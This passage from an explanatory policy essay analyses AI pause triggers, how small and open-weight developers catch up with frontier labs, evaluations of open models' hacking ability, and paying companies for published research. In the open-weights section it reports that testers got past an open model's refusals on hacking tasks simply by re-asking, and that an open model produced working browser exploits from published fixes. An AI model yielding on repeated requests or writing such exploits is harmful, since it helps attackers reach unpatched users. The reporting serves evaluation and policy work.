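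Hidden chips would matter even more during a general pause. If a covert project held 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, as one Plan A author estimated, and a pause shut down 99 per cent of other chips, the hidden ones would make up about a third of the compute still running. A government with such a secret reserve could have a strong motive to call for a pause.

The actor who controls the trigger for a ban on new training runs also controls its timing, so it could finish training its best model the day before the ban and then sell that model without competition. Buterin proposes cutting the compute for running models as well, which would limit this advantage.

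Countries may also depend on AI to different degrees. One critic of Plan A imagined that China might trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres because its economy would suffer less than America's. Threatening to do so might be enough. If a shutdown would reduce one country's output by 2 per cent and the other's by 10 per cent, the first could use the threat to win concessions on trade or territory.

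Buterin's distinction holds up under these tests, but it is a matter of degree. A measure is symmetric only if the people who impose it lose about as much as everyone else. Even a rule that names no exemptions can be asymmetric, and inspectors would have to examine hidden reserves, existing models and economic dependence to find out whether it is.

Fixed triggers would reduce the advantage of choosing when to act. Buterin suggests that both sides of the debate agree in advance on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an extremely severe pandemic. Both could accept, since sceptics don't expect these events and those who fear AI do. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a working example in stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a preset level. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement,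 since people have already ignored earlier red lines. A legal trigger with an automatic effect would be harder to ignore, though for the gravest dangers any visible disaster might come too late for a slowdown to help.

### Diminishing returns and the case for small models

The value of any restriction also depends on how soon others can build something similar. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with small budgets, whose models they call "meek", will eventually come close to the leaders. They start from a standard scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute *C* rises:

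error = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

The first term is error that no amount of compute removes. The second falls by about 30 per cent each time compute is multiplied by 10, so each tenfold increase removes less error than the one before.

Two developers begin with $1,000 each, enough for 10²⁰ operations. For both of them, better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 a year and better algorithms multiply it by another 2.8. The small developer keeps spending $1,000. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6 times a year. After *t* years, the small developer has the equivalent of 10²⁰ × 3.9ᵗ operations and the leader has 10²⁰ × 14ᵗ. Putting both into the formula gives these gaps:

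| Years | Leader's compute compared with the small developer's | Gap in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 0 |
| 3.3 | About 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | About 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | About 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. With an older version of the scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. People who only want to run a model catch up sooner because, in this analysis, the price of running a model of a given quality falls at least ninefold a year. A tenfold cut in price lets a user run a model ten times larger, which corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute.

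If this is right, a compute threshold can delay dangerous abilities but can't keep them rare. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulators would need far more monitoring, or would also have to control data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. This complicates Naam's argument, because the diminishing returns he cites against runaway AI improvement would also help dangerous abilities spread, and preventing that spread could require more state control.

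In the model, the small developer gets every algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader does. Commercial secrecy prevents this in practice, but it would be nearly true if all research were public. Publishing research could therefore shorten both the period in which restrictions work and the period in which a few insiders have a large advantage.

Two models with similar average error can also differ greatly in ability. Few words in a large collection of text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns to add may barely improve its average. In contests such as cyberattacks, financial trading and war, a slight edge may decide who wins. The leader's advantage also lasts longer on tasks with many steps, because small errors accumulate. The researchers are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error and can go beyond imitating human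 text.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best quickly gained on the overall leader on a broad knowledge test. When they compared models by size, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. Their own model is more useful as a warning that compute limits weaken with time than as a forecast of when small developers will catch up.

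### How far behind open-weight models are

Most researchers measure the gap between closed and open-weight models by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a similar index for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects these and earlier results.

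Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on long simulated attacks. The newest general measurement comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Published | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
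| May 2026 | General (Edwards and Emberson) | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking index (Lee and Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General (Raschka) | 93 days for the best open model, 177 for the best American one |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a clear trend. AISI did find that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. The gap also drops suddenly when a better open model comes out, then grows until the next one. Raschka puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no better open model had appeared.

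A restriction can quickly lose its purpose. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher in Raschka's comparison than Claude Fable 5, which the government had forced offline in June. Within five months of Fable's launch, anyone could download a model with greater general ability, though it may still have been worse at hacking, where open models are further behind.

Once somebody publishes a model's weights, the remaining safeguards are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Cost is not much of a barrier either. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI reports that another open model, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.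 Publishing a fix may therefore reveal the flaw to attackers who have no access to a restricted model.

The real gap could be longer than these figures because companies may have stronger private models, as Raschka notes, and developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. It could also be shorter, because AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That extrapolation is fragile, since a single breakthrough at a closed company could overturn it, and it comes from an organisation that promotes open software.

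A gap of three to seven months is long enough to fix known flaws and replace some vulnerable systems, but too short for access tiers to serve as permanent protection. One country would also struggle to extend the gap alone. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American companies would have stopped Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, while leaving the stronger Kimi available.

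The gap between open models and the frontier might instead last longer. Alexander notes that the newest open models cost more than $100 million to train, and asks whether a company would give away one that cost $10 billion. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from publishing weights. Restrictions would then last longer, and the few companies that still had frontier models would keep their power for longer.

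### Paying for lost secrets

A government that made AI research public would destroy property worth billions of dollars. Companies would resist, and American courts might require compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government may not take without paying. It also held that a company could not claim compensation for data it had submitted knowing that officials could disclose it. A law requiring publication might therefore give companies larger claims for existing secrets than for research done after the law took effect.

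The short gap between competitors limits what a secret is worth. If a method earns its owner an extra $500 million a month and rivals would find an equivalent in six months, publishing it today costs the owner about $3 billion. Compensating the owner might be cheap for a government that expects better regulation in return. But the company knows far more about its methods than officials do and has an incentive to exaggerate their value. If each method earned a payment, the company might also rush to discover more before the deadline. A fixed sum, based on research that existed before the government announced the law, would remove the reason to rush.

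The AI Futures Project wants companies to discover fewer new algorithms, so paying for future capability research would undermine the plan's purpose. Ordinary patents make inventors publish, but they have the same drawback because they reward invention with a temporary monopoly. An American patent also would not bind a company in China. Safety patents that reward inventors with permission to deploy stronger models add another risk.

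Companies do need a reward for safety research if rivals can use the results for free. In the earlier example, a method for detecting deception costs $50 million to develop. If it were worth $20 million to each of five companies, they would gain $100 million together, but no single company would pay for it. A subsidy of a little over $30 million would make the work worthwhile for one company. Alternatively, the inventor could charge the other four $10 million each, bringing its total benefit to $60 million.

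Licence fees would save taxpayers money, but a struggling company might skip a safety method to avoid the fee. A subsidy lets everyone use the method immediately. Officials could avoid funding mislabelled or useless projects by withholding part of the subsidy until independent researchers had reproduced the result. Publication would make reproducing it much easier.

Partial disclosure might be easier to negotiate than full publication. Companies could keep some commercially valuable algorithms secret while giving universities the weights of selected models for safety research. Academics could then study those models directly, but they could not check how a company trained its newest one. The universities would also have to protect the weights from theft, because a thief could make them public.
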